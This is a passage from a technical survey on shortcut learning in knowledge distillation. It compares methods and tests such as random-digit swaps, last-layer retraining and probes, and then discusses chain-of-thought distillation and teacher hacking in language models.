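All four datasets contain counterexamples, which make up 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. At a shortcut rate of 1 there would be nothing to reweight, and DeTT would reduce to copying the last layer and matching features. One variant does not need counterexamples because it matches features on ImageNet pictures instead of the biased dataset. The pictures don't have to show the classes in question, since the student only has to match features. This variant scored 82.1 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds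 and 80.6 per cent on the worst group for blond hair, with no information about the shortcut except what the teacher had learned.

### What each method requires

Every method here except output matching needs more than the teacher's answers, so a developer who can reach the teacher only through an online service can't use the other methods. The table compares what each method requires and how it performed when every distillation example contained the shortcut.

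| Method | Access to the teacher | Additional cost | Data used to choose settings | Results at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | Outputs | None | Varied between studies | Failed on parity; 24 to 46% on birds (chance 20%); 87 to 93% on coloured digits |
| Jacobian matching | Derivatives | Derivatives of both networks at every step | No clean set reported | Failed on parity |
| Contrastive distillation | Last hidden layer | A critic and slow training | No clean set reported | Less use of the box, but low accuracy |
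| SubDistill | Activations and derivatives at several layers | One analysis of the teacher before training | Photographs with random digits | 58 to 86% on birds |
| GradCAM matching | A late layer and its derivatives | A heatmap per image | A separate validation set | 32 to 38% on swapped backgrounds (chance 50%) |
| LRP matching | The whole network | Heatmaps for both networks and long training | Only images with the shortcut | 69 to 98% on three datasets |
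| DeTT | Last hidden layer and last layer | A second network and often a projector | A small set with known shortcuts | Not tested |

The methods differ widely in the computing resources they need. Training with LRP took about an hour on one graphics card for the coloured digits, but about 70 hours for the dogs, although that dataset has only 160 training images. GradCAM matching can take much less computation, because the developer can compute the teacher's outputs and heatmaps once and then crop or flip each heatmap along with its image. On ImageNet with 50 images per class, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues got 38.7 per cent accuracy with these stored heatmaps, compared with 37.3 per cent for output matching with the teacher running throughout. On the full dataset, the stored version did slightly worse (69.5 against 71.2 per cent). DeTT's projector makes the student larger, which may matter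 on a phone.

Requiring clean validation data is a serious limitation. A developer who has photographs with random digits for choosing SubDistill's weight could have the teacher label some of them and add them to the distillation dataset as counterexamples. The hardest case is therefore when no such photographs exist. Of the methods in the table, only LRP matching has succeeded with settings chosen entirely on images that contained the shortcut. It was tested on three datasets, all with planted shortcuts, and in each case the teacher either ignored the shortcut or was never exposed to it.

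## Testing whether the student learned the hard task

Whichever loss the developer chooses, someone has to test whether the student can recognise birds when the digit gives no help. The test needs photographs that were not used for training or for choosing settings, with digits that can be changed. If the developer used photographs with random digits to pick a loss weight, as in the bird benchmark, the test needs a new set.

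### Changing the digit

The next table gives calculated scores for two imaginary students. One reads only the digit, while the other ignores it and recognises the bird 92 per cent of the time.

| Test photographs | Reads only the digit | Reads only the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matches the species | 100% | 92% |
| Digit is random | 20% | 92% |
| Digit is always wrong | 0% | 92% |
| No digit | about 20% | 92% |

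The student that learned nothing about birds scores higher on photographs with matching digits. A developer who picks the student with the highest accuracy on ordinary held-out data would therefore pick the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues give an exact definition of the randomised-shortcut test. Let $S$ be the part of the input that holds the shortcut and $S^c$ the rest. The tester draws a labelled example $(x^S, x^{S^c}, y)$, replaces $x^S$ with the same part $\bar x^S$ of an independently drawn example, and measures

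$$A_{\text{random}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\bar x^S,x^{S^c})=y\}\big].$$

For the birds, this means giving each photograph the digit from another photograph drawn at random. Each digit still occurs as often as before and looks the same, but it no longer predicts the species. With $K$ equally common classes, the digit still matches by luck in one photograph out of $K$, so

$$A_{\text{random}}=\frac{1}{K}A_{\text{match}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

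The flip test measures $A_{\text{match}}-A_{\text{wrong}}$. A tester can estimate this difference from a randomised test by grouping the results by whether the digit matches. Showing the student each photograph with both digits gives a more precise estimate, because some birds are easier to identify than others.

As with the parity students, a high score with random digits shows that the student learned to recognize the birds, but a low score may come from a student that knows the birds and follows the digit anyway. The flip test measures only how much the digit affects the student's answers, not how well it knows the birds. A student that answers at random does no worse when the digit changes, so its flip score is as good as that of a student that identifies every bird correctly.

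Recording which wrong answers the student gives helps show whether it used the digit. If a flamingo image is marked with 0, the digit for spoonbills, and the student answers "spoonbill", it has probably followed the digit. A student that confuses birds without using the digit would give the digit's species in only about a quarter of its errors.

Shah and colleagues also reversed the randomised test, keeping the simple feature and shuffling all the complex ones. On their artificial datasets, the networks still separated the classes perfectly. When the simple feature was shuffled instead, the networks did no better than chance, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. They compared the logits as well as the answers, because a network can keep the same answer while becoming less sure of it. Shuffling the complex features left the logits essentially unchanged, so the networks did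 not use those features even to adjust their confidence.

### Removing the digit

A student that follows the digit whenever there is one may still recognise birds when the corner is empty. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a case of this in networks trained on labels. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background. They tested it on photographs with backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The scores are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

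| Training photographs | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without counterexamples scored 38.4 per cent on images with backgrounds, but it recognised the same birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a whole photograph were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird adds 3 to the logit for the right answer and a misleading background adds 5 to the logit for the wrong one, the network answers wrongly, but it answers correctly when the background is removed.

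A drop in accuracy after adding something to an image does not by itself prove that a network uses it as a shortcut. The network in the bottom row was trained on photographs without backgrounds, so it could not have learned the link between bird and background from them. It still lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, probably because they were unfamiliar clutter.

An empty space can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out a handwritten 0 or 1 and noted that the network might still use the blank area to answer. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black rectangle looks more like a 1. A student that relies on the pasted digits might likewise call every bird with an empty corner a flamingo. The tester can check for this by counting how often the student gives each answer and by filling the corner in more than one way.

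*CV-OPD* (2026) tests a distilled vision-language model by covering the part of an image that it needs to answer a question, using black masks and random noise. This removes the evidence for the right answer instead of the shortcut. A model that still answers correctly must be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as the wording of the question.

### Agreement with the teacher

On ordinary data, two accurate models must agree on most examples. If the teacher is right on a share $a_T$ of the photographs and the student on a share $a_S$, both are right on at least $a_T+a_S-1$ of them. A teacher at 98 per cent and a student at 96 per cent therefore agree on at least 94 per cent of the photographs, whichever features each one uses. This high agreement provides no evidence beyond the two accuracies.

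The teacher's mistakes are more informative. If the teacher mistakes a limpkin for a crane and the digit correctly indicates a limpkin, a student that only reads the digit will disagree with the teacher. A student that has learned to recognise birds the way the teacher does might make the same mistake. But a teacher that is right 98 per cent of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 photographs, and two models can make the same mistake because the photograph is hard.

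Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, control for such coincidences. They compare each student with two control networks that start from the same weights. One trains on the labels with the examples in a different order. The other trains like the student, but with equal probabilities for every class instead of the teacher's probabilities. They count knowledge as transferred only if the student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do on most of their measures. They then calculate the student's extra agreement with the teacher separately for photographs the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong.

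They trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and text. The largest gains in accuracy often came from training on uninformative equal probabilities, so a distilled student can improve without any information from the teacher. Where students did resemble their teachers significantly, their extra agreement over the control was usually larger on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since agreement on correct answers can rise by at most 3 percentage points if the control already agrees with 97 per cent of them.

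Abbasi distilled from two teachers for a similar reason. Soft targets also reduce overconfidence in general, so a student's resemblance to its teacher is weak evidence that it learned something specific to that teacher. One teacher was an ensemble of five networks, and every student resembled it more than the other teacher, including students trained without any teacher. Abbasi therefore subtracted the difference measured in the untaught student before attributing the rest to distillation.

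The two studies disagree about temperature. Abbasi found a teacher's individual pattern in the student only at a temperature of 4, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced the resemblance. Their loss functions may explain the difference. Abbasi multiplied the distillation loss by $T^2$, but the formula Mason-Williams and colleagues give has no such factor, so at a temperature of 4 their teacher's influence relative to the labels would shrink to roughly a sixteenth.

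To test for a shortcut, the tester should measure the divergence between student and teacher on every version of the photographs, as Wu and colleagues did with their collages. If the student reads the digits, the divergence is small when the digits match the photographs and large when the digits are random. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few photographs on which the student is confidently wrong can dominate the average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of the measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues use, compares each model's predictions with the average of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. With either measure, a small divergence is reassuring only if the teacher is accurate on the same photographs, because two models that both follow the digit will agree even when the digit misleads them.

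### Three students with the same score

In this invented example, a developer has three students of the same design, A, B and C, each trained for 20,000 steps. Their teacher scores 98 per cent with or without digits. The developer tests each student on 1,000 photographs per condition.

| Result after 20,000 steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching digits, accuracy | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Matching digits, agreement with teacher | 95% | 95% | 96% |
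| Random digits, accuracy | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Wrong digits, accuracy | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| No digits, accuracy | 21% | 24% | 79% |
| KL divergence, matching digits | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence, random digits | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| KL divergence, no digits | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The students do equally well on matching digits and equally badly on random ones. The differences between their random-digit scores are too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of a score near 20 per cent is about 1.3 points with 1,000 photographs. Only C recognises most of the birds once the digit is removed.

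Next, the developer trains a control, a new student of the same design that learns from the same teacher and the same photographs with the digits removed. The developer also trains the three students for longer and plots their accuracy on photographs with random digits. The control's accuracy is for photographs without digits, because it has never seen a digit.

| Steps | Control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
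| 5,000 | 61% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 60,000 | 91% | 21% | 47% | 22% |
| 120,000 | 91% | 20% | 86% | 22% |

The control reaches 91 per cent, so a network of this size can learn to recognise the birds. If the control had levelled off at 40 per cent, the developer would need a larger student or a better training procedure before dealing with the digits. B is a case of delayed learning. It takes about six times as long as the control to reach a similar score, and a developer who had stopped training at 20,000 steps would have mistaken it for A.

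The curves for A and C are both flat. To tell the two networks apart, the developer takes each network as it was after 20,000 steps and retrains only its last layer, on photographs with random digits. C then scores 88 per cent, so it had learned the hard feature without using it. A scores 30 per cent, the same as a network of this design that has learned only to read digits, so A had not learned the hard feature at all. B scores 37 per cent, so it had begun to learn the hard feature before that feature affected its answers.

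The repair depends on the diagnosis. C needs only its new last layer, and B needs more steps or more counterexamples. A needs different data or a different target to match, because more training on the same photographs has not helped.

A flat curve doesn't prove that A would never learn, because parity students stay at chance until they have found all the relevant bits and then improve quickly. The control's training time is a sensible unit for deciding how long to wait, since a student still at chance after several times that long is probably not just a little slow. If the audit of the data found no counterexamples, there is little reason to expect A to learn in a longer run.

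The control is informative only if the shortcut is the only difference between the two datasets. If a developer removes the shortcut by discarding every photograph with a digit, the dataset also shrinks, and the control may fail for lack of examples. Shah and colleagues kept the number of examples the same. When they removed the simple feature from their artificial data, the networks learned the complex features and reached 100 per cent accuracy. A standard image network reached 95.4 per cent on the photographs of cars and trucks without the digits.

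In one of their datasets, the simple feature could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels. Networks trained on this dataset scored 94 to 95 per cent on ordinary test data, but about 50 per cent when the simple feature was shuffled. Without the shuffled test, 95 per cent would have looked like the best score anyone could expect, but the test showed that the networks could have reached 100 per cent.

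### Retraining the last layer

The test that separated A from C works as follows:

1. The tester freezes the student, so that none of its weights can change.
2. The student processes photographs in which the digit and the species are unrelated, and the tester stores the activations that reach the last layer.
3. A new last layer, which is just a logistic regression, learns to predict the species from those activations.
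4. The tester measures its accuracy on other photographs with random digits.

If a weighted sum of the activations can identify the species, the new layer will learn that sum. Relying on the digit wouldn't improve the layer's accuracy, because the digit doesn't help identify the species in these photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues used this test on images that stack two small pictures. The upper picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut, and the lower one determines the label. The lower picture is a handwritten 7 or 9 in the easiest dataset, a coat or a dress in the next, and a car or a truck in the hardest. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights on each dataset, with the upper digit matching the label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of the training images. They then retrained the last layer on a fifth of the training data, which they had set aside and balanced so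 that all four combinations of upper and lower picture were equally common.

When the digit always matched, the networks' answers followed it completely, and they scored 0 per cent on the worst group in all three datasets. When it matched 95 or 99 per cent of the time, the retrained layer recognised the lower picture almost as well as a network trained without the digits, even for cars and trucks. At 100 per cent, the retrained layer still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, but not on the cars and trucks.

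Another control affects how much can be concluded from the results at 100 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone, without any lower pictures, and then retrained the last layer in the same way. The digit features were enough to separate the 7s from the 9s with 92.5 per cent accuracy, the clothes with 92.1 per cent, and the vehicles with 61.4 per cent. Features learned for recognising a 0, such as edges and strokes, are evidently also useful for recognising a dress.

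When the digit always matched, the network trained on both pictures beat this control only on the 7s and 9s, scoring about 99 per cent against 92. On the clothes and the vehicles, it did about as well as the control, which had never seen any. Its high score on clothes is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about them during training. When the digit matched less than 100 per cent of the time, the networks beat the control on all three datasets, so it is much safer to conclude that they learned the harder task.

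These results fit those of Shah and colleagues, who used the same combination of digits and vehicles in images where the digit always predicted the label. They examined only the networks' outputs, which followed the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the networks' internal representations. When the digit was fully reliable, they found almost no information about the vehicle beyond what the outputs showed, but they found a great deal once the digit and vehicle conflicted in 1 per cent of the examples.

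A new last layer trained on data with counterexamples can also serve as the repair mentioned earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting. This method raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on the blond hair task. The improvement on the sentence pairs was smaller, from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. All of these networks started from pretrained weights, as C might have, so some of the features the last layer used may have existed before training on the biased data.

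Ye and colleagues used their formula for dividing weight between the hard feature and the shortcut to work out when the method should fail. If the hard feature's share is a fifth, the new last layer has to multiply the mixture by five to predict the answer at full strength, which also multiplies the useless shortcut. When the hard feature is the less noisy one, the error after long training and a new last layer is at most

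$$1+\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

times the lowest possible error. If its noise variance is a quarter of the shortcut's, for example, the error is at most 25 per cent above the minimum. When the hard feature is the noisier one, the error can be much larger.

They saw the same pattern in stacked pictures with a network that started from ImageNet weights. When the hard feature was noisier than the shortcut, the network did worse on the last-layer test after training on the biased data than before, so it had lost some of what it had learned from ImageNet. In distillation, an erratic teacher could cause the same loss.

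Retraining the last layer can also recover only part of what a network would have learned from full training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images whose texture and shape belong to different classes. The network classified 21.4 per cent of them by shape, and 34 per cent after they retrained its last layer on images without their natural texture. A network trained entirely on such images classified 81.4 per cent by shape.

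### How a probe can mislead

A new last layer is an example of a probe, a small model trained to predict a feature from a frozen network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never learned the feature, because even random filters preserve much of the image and the probe can learn the feature from what they preserve. Besides reading colour from untrained networks, Hermann and Lampinen probed an AlexNet with random weights, using pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer, the probe identified either letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

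A trained student's result therefore means little until the tester has run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. A network trained only on the shortcut, as Kirichenko and colleagues used, is a stricter comparison because it has also learned the useful edge and stroke features. In the invented example, A scored 30 per cent, above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and only the comparison showed that this was not evidence that A had learned the hard task.

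A powerful probe can also learn the hard task by itself. Given enough bit strings, a probe with several layers could learn to compute parity from activations that do little more than copy the input. Using a linear probe with a limited number of examples reduces this risk, as does running the probe on the raw input to see how well it does without the network.

Conversely, a failed probe doesn't show that the student has no information about the feature. The feature may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or only in an earlier layer. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, features that were irrelevant to the task were easiest to read from the last convolutional layer and became harder to read in each layer after it. Some features that predicted the label perfectly were harder to read after training than before, because the network had come to rely on an easier feature.

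Their bit-string experiments are the closest case to the parity students. Nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones at finding a hard feature that the network was not using, yet the value of a single input bit could still be read with about 80 per cent accuracy. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the answer but had not combined it. If parity students behave the same way, replacing the last layer would not fix a student that had failed.

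A probe is more useful here than a score that compares two whole representations. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images. Two networks that had learned to recognise texture had a similarity of only 0.41, compared with 0.62 for two untrained networks. A network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature was also very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. A student that had learned to recognise the birds could therefore still score as very similar to a network that recognises only the digits.

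Testers should also be cautious about interpreting single directions in a representation. Raza and colleagues recalculated their suspected shortcut directions from resampled data. The individual directions were not stable, and even the subspace they span rotated by about 33 degrees between samples. A tester can say that a student responds to that general subspace, but should not label one direction "the digit".

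### Patch removal and heatmaps

Probes show what a network contains, while attribution methods try to show which parts of an input its answer depends on. The simplest is patch removal. Chormai and colleagues divided each photograph into 16 squares, one of which held the digit. The relevance of square $p$ is

$$R_p(x)=f_S(x)-f_S(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the student's score for its answer and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the photograph with that square replaced. They replaced the digit with a different digit and every other square with a uniform average colour.

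Suppose a student gives "flamingo" a score of 7.0. Changing the digit lowers the score to 1.5, and covering the bird's head lowers it to 6.6, so the digit has a relevance of 5.5 and the head 0.4. For the teacher, the relevances might be 0.1 and 3.0. In this invented example, only the student relies on the digit.

The comparison with the teacher is necessary because the method replaces the digit with a new digit but the other squares with plain colour. Only the new digit is evidence for another species, so the method could overestimate the digit's relevance. If the same replacement hardly changes the teacher's output, the replacement alone can't explain the change in the student's. Patch removal may also underestimate the bird's relevance, because the bird usually covers several squares. A student can still recognise a flamingo by its legs when the head is hidden.

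Chormai and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the student's and the teacher's relevance over all squares and test photographs. Of the three methods they examined this way, only SubDistill produced a positive correlation when every training photograph contained a digit. For the other two, output matching and VID, squares that raised the teacher's score tended not to raise the student's.

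Gradient-based heatmaps such as GradCAM and LRP take less computation than covering each square in turn, but they depend on more assumptions. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) states one of them, which is that the heatmaps adequately represent what each part of the input contributes. If they don't, a small distance between two networks' heatmaps doesn't show that the networks use the input in the same way. Heatmaps also can't show a cue that has no location, such as the size of a follicle.

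Testers should not use heatmaps to judge a student that was trained to match its teacher's heatmaps. The student's heatmaps will look right because the loss rewarded that match, whether or not its answers have changed accordingly. Switching the digit and counting how many answers change avoids this problem.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

All the tests so far start from a cue that the tester can name and change. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that research on simplicity bias relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. An ordinary photograph has no list of features, unlike a collage, where they are obvious.

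Counterfactual distillation, the repair method by Bender and colleagues, can also be used to search for shortcuts if the tester runs its editing and judging steps on test images. If 140 of 200 edits change the student's answer from "flamingo" to "spoonbill" without altering the bird, the student is relying on something other than the bird, and looking through those 140 pairs of original and edited images should reveal what it is. The search can find only changes that the image editor can make. If the teacher is the judge, the search will also miss any shortcut that the teacher shares.

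Guessing which cue a network relies on can lead to testing for the wrong one. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the bird was the shortcut. When the type of bird always matched the background in training, the network scored 36.1 per cent on the worst group and 92.7 per cent when the birds were removed. It was relying on the bird, even though networks are often thought to rely on backgrounds.

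Monitoring the student's confidence after release is unlikely to reveal a shortcut either. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the networks' logits stayed the same when every complex feature contradicted the simple one. A student that relies on the digit would label a flamingo marked with the spoonbill's 0 as a spoonbill, with the same confidence as for a real spoonbill.

Data from a different source or a later date can break shortcuts that nobody has thought of. If accuracy falls, the tester can sort the new examples by how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's and look for what the examples with the largest differences have in common. Accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as new kinds of input that are hard for any model.

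A student that passes all these tests may still rely on a cue that was present in every test set, or on one that matters only in combination with another. The results also apply only to the network that was tested, because a student trained from different random starting weights may behave differently, as some of Qiu and colleagues' parity networks did. The developer should therefore test the copy that will be released.

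Results can also go out of date. Abbasi tested the traffic classifiers in 18 periods spread over 35 weeks. At first, the teacher ensemble was usually better than the small student at detecting unfamiliar services, but its performance declined faster. In two of the three repetitions, the student was better after about three months.

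## Distilling language models

The bird and parity students each made a single choice from a short list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the text written so far. Choosing each token is a classification task, so an easy cue may predict some tokens of a good answer but not others.

In an invented example, a teacher must say whether 14 boxes of 6 pencils and 9 loose pencils make more than 90 pencils. It writes "14 × 6 = 84, 84 + 9 = 93, so yes". In the distillation dataset, questions happen to contain the word "please" exactly when the answer is yes. A student can predict "yes" from "please", but not 84 or 93, so the loss on those numbers still pushes it to learn arithmetic. But nothing pushes it to use the 93 when it answers, so it may write correct sums and then answer from "please". If the developer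 trains on the final answers alone, "please" predicts everything the student has to learn, as the simple bits did for the parity students at a shortcut rate of 100 per cent.

The most common method is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the teacher writes its reasoning and an answer for each question, the developer discards the examples with wrong answers, and the student learns to reproduce the rest. Developers often can't train on the teacher's probabilities instead, because many companies don't release them and different model families divide text into tokens differently. Discarding wrong answers doesn't remove the shortcut, because "please" predicts every right answer. A counterexample would be a question with "please" whose answer is no, or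 the pencil question followed by faulty arithmetic that ends in "no".

A developer who has the teacher's token probabilities can use output matching at every position. The probabilities for the first step may show other ways to begin, but after "84 + 9 =" nearly all of the probability goes to 93, so the soft target provides little information beyond the text itself. The teacher's text can also contain a shortcut. If the teacher always states the answer in its opening sentence, the student can copy the final answer from there. Texts in which the opening guess turns out to be wrong would be counterexamples to this shortcut.

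In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may never occur in the teacher's text. It can still learn shortcuts, such as linking "please" to "yes" or using stock phrases that the teacher scores highly whatever the question. The student's text provides evidence against a shortcut only where the shortcut leads to a token to which the teacher assigns low probability.

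### Reasoning that the student writes but ignores

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of student models that answer from the question without using their own reasoning. This happens partly because the teachers' explanations are flawed. Of 100 explanations written by the language model GPT-3, 42 gave no information beyond the question and 37 did not justify the answer. The paper's own teacher model wrote that Sam Harris was a Hindu and that Shiva was a Hindu god, then concluded that Harris did not worship Shiva. A student can predict that conclusion only if it does not rely on the explanation.

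Their remedy changes both the teacher's text and the student's training. The teacher sees the question $q$ and the right answer $a^*$, and picks each token $t$ of its explanation to maximise

$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*)+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*)}{P(t\mid q,a')},$$

where $a'$ is a wrong answer or a blank. The second term favours tokens that are more plausible when the teacher knows the right answer. With a wrong answer as $a'$, the share of explanations that human judges found to support the answer rose from 48 to 63 per cent, although the judges agreed with each other only moderately well. The teacher also writes explanations for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the wrong answer when it follows from the explanation. For the pencils, the student would have to answer "no" after faulty sums, despite the "please". This is a conflicting counterexample, and the developer can create one for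 every question.

Wang and colleagues tested the students by randomly replacing half of the tokens in their reasoning. On five-choice common-sense questions, a student trained on human-written explanations lost as little as 1.1 points, so it had largely ignored its reasoning. Students that learned from the improved teacher were more sensitive to the change than those that learned from its ordinary text, and training on wrong-answer explanations increased their sensitivity further. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their reasoning.

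A student that ignores its written reasoning may still have learned the hard task. The question contains everything needed to count the pencils, so a large student might do the sum internally and write steps that don't affect its answer. Changing the written reasoning cannot distinguish that student from one that relies on the word "please". *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a more suitable test, though for models trained by reinforcement learning rather than distillation. It counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with a hint in the prompt but incorrectly without it.

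Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer without asking for wrong answers. Their student learns to answer after correct reasoning and to rewrite reasoning that contains errors. They also weight the examples. If $L_r$ is the loss on the reasoning and $L_a$ the loss on the answer, an example's weight is proportional to

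$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The next table compares their method, CoPeD, with others for a student with 7 billion parameters. The first two columns give accuracy in per cent on held-out questions from the training benchmark and on average over five benchmarks. The third gives the share of cases in which two other language models judged that the student's reasoning supported its answer.

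| Training | Same benchmark | Average of five | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text, no changes | 58.5 | 44.3 | 74.2 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 31.6 | not reported |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 52.9 | 81.2 |

SCOTT did much worse here than plain distillation, although Wang and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy with other models and tasks. CoPeD's gains are large, but they are weak evidence about shortcuts because the judges read the reasoning and the answer without changing either. A student that picks "yes" because it sees the word "please", and then writes sums to match, would get full marks. The judges also differed, with one approving 80.5 per cent of the plain student's reasoning and the other 67.9 per cent.

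CoPeD's training never requires a different answer to the same question, so it supplies no counterexample to a cue in the question. Its weighting could also reduce the influence of counterexamples already in the data. The numerator in the formula equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example loses weight if the student does badly on either part. This makes sense when a high loss comes from poor teacher text. But a student that relies on the word "please" to choose its answer has its highest answer losses on the counterexamples, which would then count for less. DeTT instead gives likely counterexamples more weight.

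The quality of a teacher's reasoning also depends on what it is given before it writes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two procedures that differ only in whether the teacher sees the right answer before writing. Students scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when the teacher had seen the answer. Most of the harm came from texts that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. A student trained on such text has to guess the answer before working anything out, and can then copy it to the end. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Hiding the answer avoided the harm, but the student still did not improve in that comparison, scoring 95.1 per cent after training and 95.2 before.

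Before training, a developer can check for this habit by measuring how often the teacher puts the answer first in a small sample of text. This frequency predicted the order of the losses for eight models from four families. SCOTT also shows its teacher the answer. It favors tokens that the answer makes more likely, which might lead the teacher to put the answer first.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for harmful examples during training. It gives an example less weight if the example's gradient comes mainly from the answer tokens and does not point in a direction that improves performance on validation problems. However, if "please" appears in the same pattern in the validation problems, learning the cue improves performance on them too.

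### Teacher hacking

A student can also imitate its teacher too closely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied this with three language models from the T5 family. An oracle model stood for the truth and wrote the text that trained the teacher, and the student then learned from the teacher's text and token probabilities. The prompts came from real datasets for tasks such as summarising news articles. Because the oracle was also a model, they could measure the student's distance from the truth as well as its distance from the teacher. They define teacher hacking as training during which

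$$\mathrm{dist}(\text{student},\text{teacher})\ \text{falls while}\ \mathrm{dist}(\text{student},\text{oracle})\ \text{rises}.$$

When the student trained for 50 epochs on one fixed set of the teacher's responses, it first moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, then kept moving closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Its imitation of the teacher was still improving on prompts outside the training data. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a student memorises its training text and gets worse at imitating the teacher on new prompts.

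Using freshly generated responses, from either the teacher or the student, prevented teacher hacking, as did stopping after one to three epochs. Tiapkin and colleagues also tested half the prompts with two responses each and a fifth of the prompts with five each, keeping the total number of responses constant. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Using all the prompts and generating two or three responses to each helped. A developer without an oracle can look for teacher hacking by plotting the distance to the teacher against training time, with both axes logarithmic. With fresh data the plot was close to a straight line, and with fixed data it deviated from that line when teacher hacking began.

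In the lay summary of *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, the researchers describe students that learn "shortcuts", but they had not planted an easy cue, and the failure differs from missing a hard task:

| | Teacher hacking | Missing the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | Contain errors | May all be right |
| What the student copies | Too much, including the errors | The answers, but not how to find them |
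| Longer training | Makes it worse | May help if there are counterexamples |
| New responses to the same prompts | Prevented it | Leave a cue in the prompts in place |
| More varied prompts | Reduced it | Help if some of them break the cue |

Delayed learning can call for longer training, and teacher hacking for shorter training. A student with delayed learning may need many more epochs than the three that were safe from teacher hacking, and a developer who needs that many should generate new responses during training.

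### When every prompt still contains the cue

On-policy distillation provides new text at every step, but it usually keeps the prompts. Whether the new text can replace counterexamples depends on how the teacher scores it. In the usual form, the student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and each token $y_t$ gets the score

$$A_t=\log\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If $A_t$ is positive, the student likes the token more than the teacher does, and training makes it less likely.

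Suppose the student has done the pencil sums correctly but now writes "yes" because of "please". The teacher also predicts "yes", so $A_t$ is close to zero and the student learns nothing about its mistake. The student's arithmetic errors could help more, because they can accidentally produce counterexamples in which the sums and the shortcut conflict. If the student writes "14 × 6 = 74, 74 + 9 = 83, so", a teacher that follows the text predicts "no", while "please" still points to "yes". A teacher that ignores the faulty sums and predicts "yes" would confirm the shortcut. These counterexamples would also become rarer as the student's arithmetic improved.

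Studies from 2026 give several reasons not to rely on this. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the method changes how often the student does things it already tries. A student that never bases its answer on its sums therefore gives the teacher little to reinforce. The study's most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, also gave much worse guidance than a similar 1.7-billion-parameter model.

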